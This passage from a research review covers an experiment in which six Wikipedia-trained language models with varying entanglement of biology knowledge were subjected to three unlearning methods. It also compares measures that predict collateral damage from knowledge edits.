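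They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. They wanted to vary how far knowledge of biology was mixed with other knowledge, then remove the biology from each model and measure the damage. Biology articles made up about 3.7 per cent of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science formed a separate "adjacent" group, and all other articles formed the retained group.

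#### How the models differ

In every layer, Wybitul and colleagues reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. They then used a training method called selective gradient masking, which treats three kinds of text differently:

- biology articles update only the reserved parts
- a random 10 per cent of the other articles run with the reserved parts set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them
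- the remaining articles update the whole model as usual.

The six models used this method for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training, and ordinary training before that. The reserved neurons, about 1.6 per cent of the total, stayed in the models after training, and the unlearning methods received no information about them.

To check that the training had worked, Wybitul and colleagues took 1,024 examples from the test sets of each pair of text groups. They averaged the model's final-layer state over the tokens of each example and scaled the result to length 1. This turned each text group into a cloud of points. They then measured how far apart the clouds were with three standard statistics, one of which compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between clouds.

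Biology separated from the retained text on all three statistics as the share of masked training rose. Most of this separation came between 40 and 60 per cent, so the six models fall roughly into an entangled group of three and a separated group of three. The retained and adjacent groups also moved apart, although the training was not meant to separate them. They did so only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retained text.

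#### Three unlearning methods

Wybitul and colleagues then used three methods to remove biology from every model. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, especially on tokens the model predicts confidently, while training on retained text to preserve performance on it. Weight divergence regularisation trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their starting values. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes a middle layer's activations on biology text in random directions and keeps its activations on retained text stable. RMU changes only the feed-forward weights of three layers.

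A stronger setting removes more biology knowledge but usually does more damage, so comparing single runs would be misleading. They therefore ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds, and found the best trade-off for each model. They then compared the damage, measured as the rise in loss on other text, at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

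| Unlearning method | Cost on retained text, entangled model compared with separated ones | Cost on adjacent text |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times as high, with overlapping errors | Same order, with overlapping errors |
| Representation misdirection | About 4 times as high | No clear order |

All three methods generally did less damage to more separated models. The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent, where the trade-offs fall into the same two groups as the separation measurements. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. The model with 20 per cent masked training was an exception under RMU, doing about as well as the separated models.

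Weight divergence may depend less on entanglement because its objective includes no biology text. It moves the weights away from their original values and relies on training to restore the retained knowledge. The other two methods target biology, so they can benefit more when biology is separate from the retained knowledge.

The results for adjacent text are especially relevant to interference because none of the methods used this text for training, so nothing repaired the damage during unlearning. The fourfold difference under weighted gradient ascent therefore can't come simply from separated models being easier to repair with the same data.

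#### How strong the evidence is

This is the most direct evidence in this section that shared structure causes damage, because differences between facts or algorithms cannot explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. Masked training also concentrates biology knowledge in a small part of the model, so some of the benefit may come from where that knowledge is stored rather than from its separation.

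The models may also have started with different amounts of biology knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's losses relative to its own starting point, but an equal rise in loss need not mean that two models forgot the same amount. They repeated unlearning with five seeds but had only one trained model at each level of masking. The results form two clear groups, with an exception under one method, so they are better evidence for a difference between high and low entanglement than for a steady relationship across all levels.

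#### Why this is not a count of shared neurons

The separation statistics compare the model's final states, after every layer has contributed. They don't use task neuron sets, a cutoff or a ranking of neurons. Two topics could end up far apart even if they use the same neurons at different activation levels, or close together if they use different neurons whose output vectors point the same way.

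The training method probably reduced the sharing of neurons, since it gave biology some neurons of its own. But Wybitul and colleagues did not measure neuron overlap, so their results cannot show whether overlap tracked the separation statistics or would have predicted the damage as well as those statistics did. Their experiment therefore supports only the general idea behind overlap forecasts.

### Comparing the predictors

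The next table summarises how each measure relates to damage. The studies used different models and outcomes, so it cannot rank the measures.

| Measure | Models | Relation to damage |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing effect (Hase and colleagues) | GPT-J | Adds at most 2 points of explained variance |
| Gradient similarity (Qin and colleagues) | GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B | Not significant, despite correlations of up to 0.85 with wanted spread |
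| Similarity of new and old subjects (Kaplan and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Same order as forgetting in four groups |
| Key proximity (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-J | Damage rises, no coefficient |
| Gradient similarity (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-J | Weak |
| Density of preserved facts (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-J | Damage rises most clearly, no coefficient |
| Closeness to deleted examples (Dolgova and Stich) | Image classifiers | Damage rises with closeness |
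| Separation of final states (Wybitul and colleagues) | Six models with 254 million parameters | Cost about 4 times lower with two methods, 1.3 times with a third |

Measures of similarity between representations were better indicators of damage than gradient similarity. This is surprising because gradients were good at identifying important neurons in ablation tests. One possible reason is that the editing methods make large changes designed to protect other facts, so the direction of a small gradient step is a poor guide to what they do. But only Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure on the same edits, and they used a single model.

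None of the studies covered here compares neuron-set overlap with these other predictors on the same edits. SIMU and selective pruning both used importance scores to choose which units to change, but neither compared ways of predicting the damage. Huang and colleagues cite another measure of entanglement between facts, which Baser and colleagues proposed in 2026 to predict the side effects of edits.

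The missing comparison would need little extra work because Huang and colleagues already recorded the activations of the edited layer's neurons for every fact. Keeping the top 1 per cent of neurons for each fact and computing the Jaccard overlap between these sets would show whether the cutoff discards useful information that the cosine similarity keeps. The six Wikipedia models would allow a similar test for whole topics, comparing the neuron sets for biology and for the retained text in each model.
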